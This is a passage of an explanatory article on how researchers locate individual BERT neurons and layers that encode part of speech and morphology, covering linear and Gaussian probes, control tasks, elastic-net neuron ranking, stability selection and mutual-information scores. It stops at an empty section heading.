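# Neurons for part of speech and morphology in BERT, and the layers they lie in

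## What a neuron, a layer and a probe are in studies of BERT

BERT is a neural network for processing text, which researchers at Google published in 2018. It takes a sentence and returns a long list of numbers for each piece of it. The numbers depend on both the piece and its surroundings, and other programs can use them to find names, answer questions or classify texts. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the pieces at random, masked most of these, and had the network predict the originals. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. The text had no grammatical labels, but BERT's numbers still contain a good deal of information about grammar. Since 2019, researchers have tried to find which individual numbers carry a word's part of speech or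 tense, and how deep in the network they lie.

### From a sentence to 9,984 numbers

Most of the English results concern BERT-base, the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues described. It first splits its input into sub-words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are in the vocabulary whole, while a rarer one such as *unhurriedly* might be split into *un*, *hurried* and *ly*. Each sub-word is a token, as are the special markers that open the input and separate its sentences. For each token, BERT looks up a vector of 768 numbers that represents the sub-word, then adds two more of the same length, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to. The sum is the token's vector at layer 0, the embedding layer. Neighbouring words don't affect this vector, so *walk* contributes the same sub-word vector in *they walk* and in *a walk*.

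Twelve transformer layers follow, with the same design but separate weights. The design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) and has two parts. The first part, self-attention, is the only place where information passes between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens in the input, turns the results into weights that sum to one, multiplies each token's value by its weight, and adds up the products. BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads" of 64 numbers each, which together make 768 again. The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

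The attention and feed-forward parts each add their result to the incoming vector and then normalise the sum. The output of each is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector, Sublayer is the attention or feed-forward computation, and LayerNorm brings the 768 sums to a standard scale. (*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) compares this order with others.) So the 300th number of a token's vector at layer 6 is the 300th number at layer 5 after two additions and two rescalings. A grammatical signal found at layer 6 may therefore have arisen there, or at an earlier layer such as layer 2 and persisted.

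Each token has 13 vectors of 768 numbers, one from layer 0 and one from each of the 12 transformer layers, for a total of 9,984 numbers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) searched all 9,984 at once. Other studies have worked within single layers of m-BERT, which has the same width and number of layers but was trained on text in about a hundred languages. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) examined only the final layer, and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examined layers 2, 7 and 12 separately. "Fifty neurons" can therefore mean fifty out of 9,984 or fifty out of 768, depending on the paper.

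BERT splits some words into sub-words, each with its own vector, but grammatical labels apply to whole words, so every study needs a rule for representing a split word. Durrani and colleagues use the vector of the last sub-word. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues average the vectors of all the sub-words, as do Antverg and Belinkov. BERT's designers used the first sub-word in their test on recognising names. The choice probably matters for morphology. English puts its inflections at the end of the word, so the last sub-word will often be the suffix, and at layer 0 its vector contains no information about the rest of the word.

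### Two things called a neuron

In a footnote of their 2020 paper, Durrani and colleagues define a neuron as one dimension of a representation, even when that representation is the output of a whole transformer layer. For example, the 300th number in the vector at layer 6 is a neuron, and its value differs for each word in each sentence. A survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, uses a broader definition that includes a single dimension of the output of any component, so an attention head has 64 neurons and a layer has 768.

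A separate literature uses "neuron" for the 3,072 intermediate numbers inside the feed-forward block. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked there for units that express facts such as the capital of Ireland, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) uses the word in the same way. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 such units. Some of them affect grammar too. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, traced BERT's choice between *this* or *that* and *these* or *those* largely to two units, one for the singular and one for the plural. The singular unit has the index 2,096, which is too high for a coordinate of a 768-number vector.

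A feed-forward unit is an intermediate step within one layer, and its value affects the rest of the network only after being compressed with the others back to 768 numbers. A coordinate of the layer's output combines contributions from many such units, the attention heads and all the layers below. A finding about one kind of unit therefore does not carry over to the other. Research on part of speech and morphology has mostly studied coordinates of the layer output, so "neuron" below means one of these coordinates unless the text mentions the feed-forward block.

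### Tags and attributes

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical class in its sentence. The English studies take their tags from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus that uses a set of 45 tags. A morphological attribute is a property, such as number or tense, that has a fixed set of values. The sentence *The dogs chased a cat* illustrates both, as well as suffixes, which *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* (Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad, 2023) added as a prediction task.

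| Word | Penn Treebank tag | Morphological attribute | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | DT (determiner) | definiteness = definite | none |
| dogs | NNS (plural noun) | number = plural | -s |
| chased | VBD (past-tense verb) | tense = past | -ed |
| a | DT (determiner) | definiteness = indefinite | none |
| cat | NN (singular noun) | number = singular | none |

Penn tags contain some morphology. NNS differs from NN only in number, so a neuron that helps to separate these two tags is a neuron for number, even if a paper calls it a part-of-speech neuron. The tags also fall into closed classes, which are small fixed sets of words such as determiners, and open classes such as nouns and verbs, which keep gaining words.

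English has little inflection, and its nouns have no case endings, which is one reason studies of attributes have used m-BERT. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used annotated text in 36 languages and a shared inventory of attributes in which case alone has 32 possible values. A word can have several attributes at once: English *has* is third person, singular and present. The values also depend on context, since *make* is singular in *I make* and plural in *They make*. The classifier in these studies usually gets only words that have the attribute, so Antverg and Belinkov do not have it predict gender for *pizza*, which has none.

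### Probes, and what they memorise

Researchers train a probe to find out whether a vector contains information about a word's label. They run annotated sentences through BERT, record the activations, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict each word's label from them without changing BERT's weights. The most common kind of probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies every neuron's activation by a weight specific to that label, then adds the products and a constant. It predicts the label with the highest total. A whole-layer probe takes all 768 neurons of one layer as input. With 45 tags, it has 34,560 weights, and a probe on all 9,984 neurons has 449,280.

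That gives the probe a lot of room to memorise, which makes high accuracy hard to interpret. The vector may encode the label, or the probe may recognise the word and return its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can do the second. A control task gives every word type (every distinct word, however often it occurs) a random label from the same tag set, drawn according to the tags' real frequencies. The word keeps that label wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise the word.

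Suppose a test text has 100 words, all of which occurred in the training text. Ninety have their usual tag, and ten do not, like *walk* in *a long walk* when the training text used it mainly as a verb. A probe that has only memorised one tag per word scores 90% on the real task. The control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so *walk* might always be a determiner and *the* always a past-tense verb. The same kind of probe scores 100% on this task because no word changes its tag. A probe that responds to a signal shared by all verbs, but cannot tell one verb from another, might also reach 90% on the real tags. On the random tags it would do little better than guessing, with a score of perhaps 15%.

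Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Selectivity is −10 points for the memorising probe and 75 for the other, though their real accuracies are equal. Actual probes lie in between. Hewitt and Liang worked with ELMo, a slightly older model built on recurrent networks. Their linear probe reached 97.2% on Penn tags and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags but made the probe far more able to memorise. On BERT, the linear probe of Durrani and colleagues got 96.04% of tags right from all 9,984 neurons, with a selectivity of 14.45, so the same kind of probe must have got about 82% of the random tags right.

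Memorising can also distort comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was clearly higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead might arise because it is closer to the input, which makes individual words easier to recognise. Part-of-speech probes on BERT's lowest layers have the same problem. It is worst for closed-class words, because a probe can tag most of them correctly by memorising a short list of words and their usual tags.

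*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that a control task is nothing like language, because *love* can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed label in the control task, and the ideal model for such a task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seems to mislead. Its method prompts the language model itself for the label instead of training a separate classifier on the activations, and it scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests ranked it best. The likely flaw in the measure is the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, when the representation may itself make words easy to recognise. Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that memorising could explain a result,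 not as proof that grammar is absent.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents this measure as the standard check on a probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to much larger models by assigning the random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word.

Niu and colleagues make the more basic objection that neuron studies using probes examine an auxiliary model trained on BERT's output instead of BERT itself. This is partly right, because the activations are BERT's own but the weights that make one neuron look more important than another belong to the probe. A control task can show that the probe had little opportunity to memorise, but only changing the neurons can test whether BERT relies on them.

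### Where the neurons lie, and how few are enough

One question about part of speech and morphology is where the relevant neurons lie among BERT's 13 layers. When the neuron studies of BERT began, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) had already given a well-known answer for whole layers. It reported that they follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, with part-of-speech tagging first, then parsing, name recognition, semantic roles and coreference. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) finds a similar build-up from local features to clause patterns in layers 3 to 7, but Niu and colleagues doubt that layers are the right unit of explanation.

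The other part is how few neurons are enough to predict a label about as well as all of them do. The information is localised if a handful are enough and distributed if it takes hundreds, though some papers use the terms "focal" and "dispersed". Researchers can't test every combination, since a single layer of 768 neurons contains nearly 2 × 10²² different sets of ten. They need to rank the neurons by importance first, and the answers to both parts depend on the ranking method they choose.

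## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

Linguistic Correlation Analysis (LCA) ranks neurons by their weights in a linear probe, on the assumption that the neurons with the largest weights matter most to the probe's decisions. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks that translated sentences or predicted the next word. Durrani and colleagues applied it to BERT in 2020 and automated a step previously done by hand. Their 2023 article added multilingual models and another baseline.

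### One probe on all 13 layers

The method joins a word's 13 vectors end to end into one vector z, so that all 9,984 neurons compete within a single probe. The part-of-speech data of Durrani and colleagues had 36,557 training sentences and 44 different tags. Let θ stand for all of the probe's weights and θ_t for those that belong to tag t, so that the tag's score is θ_t · z. A softmax turns the 44 scores into probabilities that sum to one:

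P(t | z) = exp(θ_t · z) / Σ_t′ exp(θ_t′ · z)

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ_i log P(t_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct tag t_i of each word i. The other two terms penalise large weights, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties. Zou and Hastie (2005) proposed this combination of penalties in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*.

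The L1 penalty, λ₁ Σ|θ|, grows in proportion to the size of each weight. Cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty as much as cutting another from 1.02 to 1.01, so the weight of a neuron that helps only slightly falls to zero or close to it. The L2 penalty, λ₂ Σθ², grows with the square of each weight. The same two cuts reduce it by 0.0003λ₂ and 0.0203λ₂, so it acts mainly on large weights and favors spreading the probe's reliance over many neurons. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both penalties because they expected a network to contain some neurons devoted to a single property and some groups that carry a property jointly.

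### From weights to a ranking

LCA ranks the neurons for a tag by the absolute value of their weights. It ignores the sign because either a high or a low activation can identify a tag. In a translation model, for example, Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron with strongly positive activations for third-person present verbs such as *supports* and strongly negative ones for past forms such as *misappropriated*.

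A ranking for the whole tag set has to merge 44 of these lists. For each tag, the algorithm adds up the absolute weights and takes the smallest group of top neurons that holds p% of the total. It starts with a small p and puts the neurons from every tag's group at the top of the ranking. Then it raises p, forms the groups again, and appends any neurons not yet in the ranking, repeating this until p reaches 100.

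Take three neurons and two tags:

| Neuron | Weight for noun | Weight for verb |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each column sums to 1, and p rises in steps of 10%. At 10%, A alone holds enough of the mass for noun and C alone holds enough for verb, so A and C enter the ranking together. Nothing changes up to 60%. At 70%, A no longer holds enough for noun, so B enters the ranking too and brings the share to 90%. Verb still needs only C, which holds exactly 70%. The final order is A and C, tied, and then B. With 44 tags, dozens of neurons can tie for first place. Smaller steps in p do not separate them, because every tag contributes at least one neuron at the first step.

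The algorithm uses shares of each tag's mass because some tags may have smaller weights overall. If the noun weights were ten times smaller (0.06, 0.03 and 0.01), the shares and the ranking would stay the same. With these smaller weights, adding up each neuron's raw weights across the two tags would instead give C 0.71, B 0.23 and A 0.16, which puts A last even though it is the best neuron for nouns. The drawback of using shares is that a rare tag, such as the one for interjections, influences the order as much as the tag for singular nouns.

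LCA ranks the neurons with a single trained probe, which also yields a separate ranking for each tag. Classical variable-selection methods would train a new model for every candidate set, or at least for every neuron they consider adding. Durrani and colleagues judged this infeasible for so many neurons.

### Choosing the two penalties

The ranking depends on λ₁ and λ₂. A larger λ₁ concentrates the weight on fewer neurons, and a larger λ₂ spreads it out. Dalvi and colleagues tried a grid of values for English part-of-speech tagging on a translation model and picked a pair by eye. Without penalties, the probe reached 94.01% accuracy. Raising λ₁ alone to 0.001 reduced accuracy to 82.80%, while raising λ₂ alone to the same value lowered it by only 0.3 points. They chose 0.00001 for both, which gave 93.40%, and kept these values for all their experiments.

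Durrani and colleagues found this manual choice cumbersome and prone to error. They replaced it with a search for the pair that has the highest score S:

S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l)

A_t is the probe's accuracy when all neurons except the top 20% in its own ranking are set to zero, and A_b is its accuracy when all except the bottom 20% are. A large difference between them means the weights sharply separate important neurons from unimportant ones. The second term subtracts the accuracy lost to the penalties, where A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties and A_l is the accuracy of the probe under test, both with all neurons. This guards against a very high λ₁, which picks out a few neurons clearly but makes the probe bad at tagging.

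The paper sets α and β to 0.5, so one more point of separation offsets one lost point of accuracy. In practice the first term is much larger. For the BERT part-of-speech probe it is about 0.5 × (90.16 − 16.86) = 36.65, whereas a pair of penalties that lowered accuracy by five points would subtract only 2.5. The search gave λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01 for this probe. The same values had reduced accuracy to 81.80% on the translation model of Dalvi and colleagues, but the BERT probe still got about 96% of the tags right.

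The 2023 article by Durrani and colleagues describes the search inconsistently. According to its text, A_t and A_b come from the trained probe with most of its inputs set to zero, but its pseudocode trains new probes on the reduced inputs. Retraining could change the result a good deal, because a new probe can learn to use whatever neurons remain. In one translation model, the top tenth of the neurons scored 54 points higher than the bottom tenth on English tagging without retraining, but only 8.5 points higher with it.

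### The 20% zeroing test

To check the ranking on BERT, Durrani and colleagues ran the trained part-of-speech probe on new sentences and set all but 20% of its inputs to zero. This left about 2,000 neurons. They did not retrain the probe. The 2023 article gives these averages over three runs:

| Neurons kept | Tags correct |
|---|---|
| All | 96.16% |
| Top 20% of the LCA ranking | 90.16% |
| 20% chosen by plain weight magnitude | 67.89% |
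| Random 20% | 28.45% |
| Bottom 20% of the LCA ranking | 16.86% |

The probe loses six points when it keeps only the top fifth of the neurons, and nearly 68 when it keeps a random fifth. Random neurons are a fairer comparison than the bottom fifth, because the search had already chosen penalties that widen the gap between the top and bottom neurons.

The result for plain weight magnitude suggests that merging the tags by shares matters. The article doesn't explain how it reduces a neuron's 44 weights to one magnitude, but if it pools them across tags, tags with large weights would dominate the ranking, as in the example with nouns and verbs. The article says this baseline did about as well as random selection in most cases. On BERT, that holds for the two other tasks, tagging word meanings and marking phrases, where the baseline was slightly worse than random. On part of speech, it was far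 better than random, though still 22 points behind LCA.

The test shows that the ranking describes the probe well, which is not very surprising because neurons with large weights tend to contribute most to the scores. The 28.45% is not evidence that a random fifth of BERT lacks grammatical information. Training fitted the weights to work with all 9,984 inputs at once, and a new probe trained on random neurons does far better. Setting a neuron to zero can also change the probe's answer even when the neuron carries no information about grammar. If its activation stays near 2 for every word, it adds a fixed amount to each tag's score, and setting it to zero removes that amount and shifts the scores.

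The ranking also seems to work less well for detailed morphology, at least in the older models. Dalvi and colleagues ran the same test on French with tags that combine several attributes, such as future tense, third person and singular. Keeping only the top 20% of a translation model's neurons reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 56.3%. With ordinary French part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 79.4%. One likely reason is that finer tags require more distinctions, and the neurons for these don't all fit into the top 20%.

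As a more direct check, Durrani and colleagues listed the words that activate a top neuron most strongly. One of BERT's top neurons for *-ing* verb forms is number 249 at layer 0. The five words that activated it most strongly were *requiring*, *eliminating*, *creates*, *citing* and *happening*. *Creates* is not an *-ing* form, so even a neuron near the top of the list can respond strongly to words that don't have its tag.

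### Why near-copies make the weights unstable

A weight shows how much the probe relies on a neuron given all the other neurons it can use. This makes the ranking unreliable when two neurons carry nearly the same information. Suppose neurons A and B always have identical activations, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them to recognise plural nouns. It makes the same predictions whether it puts 1 on A and 0 on B, the reverse, or 0.5 on each.

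If the only penalty is L1, its value is also the same for every split, because the absolute weights always add up to 1. Zou and Hastie proved that all such splits are equally good. The probe may therefore rank A near the top and B at the bottom, and a small change in the data or the starting weights could reverse them. An L2 penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the probe gives both neurons equal weight. Equal weights also distort the ranking, because A and B share the weight of 1 that either would get alone. Both now rank below a third neuron with a weight of 0.6, and ten copies would get only 0.1 each.

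The elastic net includes an L2 penalty, so exact copies always get equal weights. For near-copies the protection is weaker. Zou and Hastie showed that, in linear regression on standardised inputs, the gap between the weights of two neurons with correlation ρ is at most proportional to

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

provided that the two weights have the same sign. The numerator is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99 and 0.45 for a correlation of 0.9. Dividing by a small λ₂ makes the limit so loose that it hardly constrains the weights. The formula does not carry over exactly to a softmax probe, but the lesson probably does: a weak L2 penalty, such as the 0.00001 that Dalvi and colleagues used, may do little to keep the weights of near-copies together.

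BERT probably has many neurons that are near-copies of each other, and LCA's first step feeds them all to one probe. Since each layer only adds to the vector it receives and rescales it, a neuron will often resemble the one at the same position a layer below. If the probe can use either, which one it relies on may be nearly arbitrary, and so may the layer to which the ranking assigns the information. Averaging accuracy over three runs, as Durrani and colleagues did, cannot reveal the problem, because accuracy can stay the same while the selected neurons change.

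### Keeping the neurons that repeated fits select

One remedy is to train the probe many times on different parts of the data and keep only the neurons that it selects nearly every time. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* for a different task, telling AI-written text from human-written text. They used the vector of the opening [CLS] token from each of the 12 transformer layers, a total of 9,216 neurons. They first rescaled every neuron's activations to the same mean and spread, so that the size of a weight would not depend on the scale of the activations.

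They selected neurons with a probe that had only an L1 penalty, strong enough to set most weights to exactly zero. For each of six AI text generators, they randomly divided 7,500 texts into five parts and trained on four parts at a time. They did this with three different divisions, which gave 15 fits. A neuron counted as stable if its weight was non-zero in at least 12 of the 15 fits (80%). Depending on the generator, 91 to 146 neurons had a non-zero weight in at least one fit, but only 45 to 62 were stable. A new probe trained on just the stable neurons detected AI text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe trained on all 9,216 neurons.

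The 15 fits selected mostly the same neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald measured the overlap of two fits as the number of neurons that both selected divided by the number that at least one selected. The average overlap was between 0.67 and 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 80% to 86% of their neurons. Some of this agreement arises because any two fits shared roughly three quarters or more of their training texts.

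The overlap also depended heavily on the amount of data. With 1,000 texts instead of 7,500, at the same penalty, it was between 0.14 and 0.50. If part-of-speech probes behave similarly, LCA's rankings are probably least reliable for rare tags, which have few examples. Even if one method gives stable results, another may pick different neurons. Scoring each neuron separately by how well it distinguished the two kinds of text produced sets that overlapped with the L1 probe's by only 0.05 to 0.19.

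The 80% rule resembles a general statistical method for choosing variables that Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) proposed in *Stability Selection*. Their method repeats the selection on random subsamples, and they proved that it can limit the number of false discoveries. It usually draws only half of the data each time, so its fits share less data than those of Blicharz and Grunwald, and agreement among its fits is stronger evidence.

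Near-copies make repeated selection necessary, but it handles them poorly. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved in a simple case that a probe with an L1 penalty tends to pick one of two equally good near-copies, each with equal probability. With q copies, each appears in about 1/q of the fits. Two interchangeable neurons would each appear in about half, so the 80% rule would discard both, even though every fit needed one of them. If the 15 fits were independent, each neuron would have less than a 2% chance of being selected the required 12 times. But the fits share most of their data, so an accident of the sample might cause the same copy to be picked every time, making it look more important than it is.

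Faletto and Bien illustrated the problem with simulated data in which ten variables were close copies of one strong signal. The fits selected many weaker variables more often than any of the ten, although each of the ten was a better predictor. To solve this, they group the copies and count how often a fit selects any member of the group. In BERT, such a group might be the same coordinate in several neighbouring layers. The count could then show that the coordinate carries number or tense, but not which of those layers it belongs to.

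## Choosing sets of neurons by how well they predict together

Neurons that are near-copies of each other make a ranking by weights unreliable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) instead scored sets of m-BERT neurons by how well a probe predicts an attribute from each set alone. Adding an exact copy of a neuron already in the set doesn't improve the prediction, so the search has no basis for choosing the copy, but which of the two it picks first is still arbitrary.

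### The subset-selection problem

Let h be a word's vector, C a set of neurons, and h_C the activations of those neurons only. The task is to find the set of k neurons with the highest log-likelihood on held-out words:

C* = argmax_{|C| = k} Σ_n log p(v_n | h_C,n)

Here v_n is the correct value for word n, such as past tense, and p is the probability that a probe trained on C gives it. Unlike accuracy, log-likelihood is higher when the probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 than when it gives 0.6.

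An exhaustive search would train a separate probe for every possible set, and a layer of 768 neurons has about 10⁷⁹ sets of 50. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient algorithm always finds the best set.

A greedy search adds one neuron at a time, always the one that raises the score most. With an ordinary probe, even this search takes 37,175 trainings to choose fifty neurons for one attribute in one language, because choosing the first neuron takes 768 trainings, the second 767, and so on. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues approximate the total as 768 × 50 = 38,400.

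### One Gaussian per attribute value

Their solution was a probe that needs only one fit for all sets. It describes how the activations are distributed for each value of the attribute. For value v, it uses a multivariate Gaussian with a mean vector μ_v, which holds the average activation of each neuron, and a covariance matrix Σ_v, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. The probe also needs p(v), the share of words that have value v. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value for a new word:

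p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

where N is the Gaussian density.

If a group of variables is jointly Gaussian, so is every subgroup, and the subgroup's mean and covariance consist of entries from the full group's. A probe for neurons 3 and 300 therefore uses entries 3 and 300 of each mean vector and the four entries in rows and columns 3 and 300 of each covariance matrix. A linear probe for a subgroup can't be extracted from the full probe this way, because training fits all the weights together.

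Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 0 for present-tense verbs and 2 for past-tense verbs, with a variance of 1 for both, and the two tenses are equally common. The Gaussian density at activation x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2), where μ is the mean for that tense. For a verb with an activation of 1.5, this gives exp(−1.125) = 0.325 for the present and exp(−0.125) = 0.882 for the past. The probability of past tense is therefore 0.882 / (0.325 + 0.882), or about 0.73.

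### What a second neuron adds

Now add a second neuron with the same means and variance, and let its activation also be 1.5. How much it helps depends on how strongly the two neurons correlate among verbs of the same tense:

| Correlation within each tense | Probability of past tense |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 1 (exact copy) | 0.73 |

On its own, the second neuron predicts as well as the first in every row. A method that scores neurons separately would rank them equally, even when adding the second to the first improves prediction very little.

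Conversely, a neuron that doesn't help predict tense by itself can help when combined with another. Suppose the second neuron has a mean of 0 in both tenses but a correlation of 0.9 with the first, and its activation is −0.5. If the verb is past, both neurons are half a unit below their means, which is common when two neurons are so closely correlated. If the verb is present, the first is 1.5 units above its mean while the second is 0.5 below, which almost never happens. Including the second neuron therefore raises the probability of past tense from 0.73 to more than 0.9999.

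A greedy search can find this second neuron once it has picked the first. It is more likely to miss a useful pair when neither neuron is useful alone. For example, two neurons could each have the same mean and variance in both tenses, but be positively correlated in past-tense verbs and negatively correlated in present-tense ones. The Gaussian probe can represent this pattern because it has a separate covariance matrix for each tense, but picking either neuron first would not improve its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov note that the risk of missing the best set grows with the size of the set, because the search tries a smaller share of the possibilities.

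For small sets, the later paper *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used an exact optimisation algorithm that can prove which set of inputs to a linear classifier is best. It applied the algorithm to units in the feed-forward blocks of Pythia, a family of text-generating models. To reduce computation, it first kept only the units whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The proof covers only these units, and the filter would discard the helpful second neuron described above, whose mean is the same in both tenses.

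Gurnee and colleagues also give a reason why small sets may be harder to find in layer outputs. A feed-forward block applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, which somewhat favors representing a feature in a single unit. A layer's output has no comparable step, so a feature could just as well be represented by a combination of many coordinates.

### The prior and the greedy loop

The simplest way to fit the Gaussians is to use the mean and covariance of the training words. This requires estimating 296,064 numbers for each value, and some values have few examples. The Irish training text, for instance, had only 327 feminine words. When there are fewer words than neurons, some combinations of neurons do not vary at all in the sample, so the Gaussian has no valid density over the full 768 dimensions.

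Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prevented this with a prior, an assumption about the parameters that the data then update. They used a standard one for Gaussians, the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart distribution, and took the most probable parameters after the update. With their settings, the estimate for all 768 neurons works out at roughly

Σ_v = (D + N_v S_v) / (N_v + 1,540)

where N_v is the number of training words, S_v is their sample covariance, and D is a matrix with the neurons' variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. D guarantees that every combination of neurons varies at least a little.

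As a side effect, the 1,540 in the formula's denominator shrinks all the variances. They fall to about 86% of their sample values for English past-tense verbs, which had 9,359 training examples, but to about 18% for Irish feminine words. Gaussians that are too narrow exaggerate differences between values, so the probe is probably overconfident where data are scarce.

After fitting the Gaussians on the training text, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used a separate validation text to choose neurons. They computed the log-likelihood for each neuron alone and kept the best one, then tested it together with each of the other 767, and kept adding neurons this way until they had 50. They added neurons even when the log-likelihood fell, because a neuron could still improve accuracy. They used a third text for the final evaluation. All the experiments, on 36 languages and two models, took less than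 three days on a single graphics processor.

### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy can be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. In Latin, the Gaussian probe got slightly over 65% of words right on average, but always guessing the commonest value would also have scored about 65%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore relied mainly on mutual information, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the attribute:

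MI(V; h_C) = H(V) − H(V | h_C)

H(V) is the entropy of the attribute, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v). It is 1 bit for two equally common tenses and 0.47 bits when one of them accounts for 90% of verbs. H(V | h_C) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would require knowing the true distribution of BERT's activations.

The probe provides an upper limit on it. The average of −log₂ p(v | h_C) for the correct values on held-out words is the probe's cost in bits, and in expectation no probe can have a lower cost than the true remaining uncertainty. Subtracting this cost from H(V) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Dividing by H(V) puts attributes with different entropies on one scale:

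normalised MI ≥ 1 − (average cost in bits) / H(V)

The score is 1 if the probe gives every correct value a probability of 1, and 0 if it does no better than someone who knows only how common each value is. If the two tenses are equally common and the probe gives the correct one a probability of 0.73 every time, the loss is 0.45 bits and the score is 0.55.

The score can also be negative, because a confident mistake greatly increases the average loss. Suppose a probe gives the correct tense a probability of 0.99 for nine verbs and one in a million for the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but its average loss is about 2 bits and its score about −1. The true mutual information can't be below zero, so a negative score only shows that the probe is a poor model of the activations.

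### When activations are not Gaussian

Adding a neuron can never reduce the true mutual information, since a good probe could always ignore the neuron, but the Gaussian probe's estimate sometimes falls. For grammatical case, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show curves for five languages that rise and then decline as the search adds neurons.

A neuron with occasional spikes can cause such a decline. Suppose its activations have the same distribution in both tenses, but by chance a few more spikes occur among the past-tense training verbs. The probe fits a mean of 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 for the present and 1.2 for the past. If a present-tense verb then has an activation of 8, the past is about 14,700 times as likely as the present under these two Gaussians, so this useless neuron can add almost 14 bits to the loss on a single word.

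To deal with the declines, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the best estimate that any subset of the chosen neurons reached. This is reasonable, because the larger set must contain at least as much information as its subsets. But their curves can then never fall, so a flat stretch may mean either that the added neurons carry no new information or that the probe cannot model them.

The Gaussian assumption also affects which neurons the search finds. In fastText, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two neurons that are informative about Portuguese number but do not look jointly Gaussian. They found these neurons only with a more flexible mixture of distributions, not with the Gaussian probe. Antverg and Belinkov later found cases in m-BERT where the Gaussian probe did worse than always guessing the most common value.

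More recent measurements suggest that the activations of single neurons are often close to Gaussian. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, grouped the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a text-generating model, by categories such as news topic or sentiment. In their five datasets, between 91% and almost 100% of neurons had a cumulative distribution that stayed within 10 percentage points of a Gaussian's. Kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when extreme values are more common, averaged between 3.2 and 4.0.

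This gives the Gaussian probe only limited support. Rare extreme values hardly affect the 10-point test, but they lower log-likelihood the most. Haider and colleagues also examined neurons one at a time, whereas the probe requires all of them to be jointly Gaussian. In addition, the categories were not grammatical.

### One linear probe for random sets

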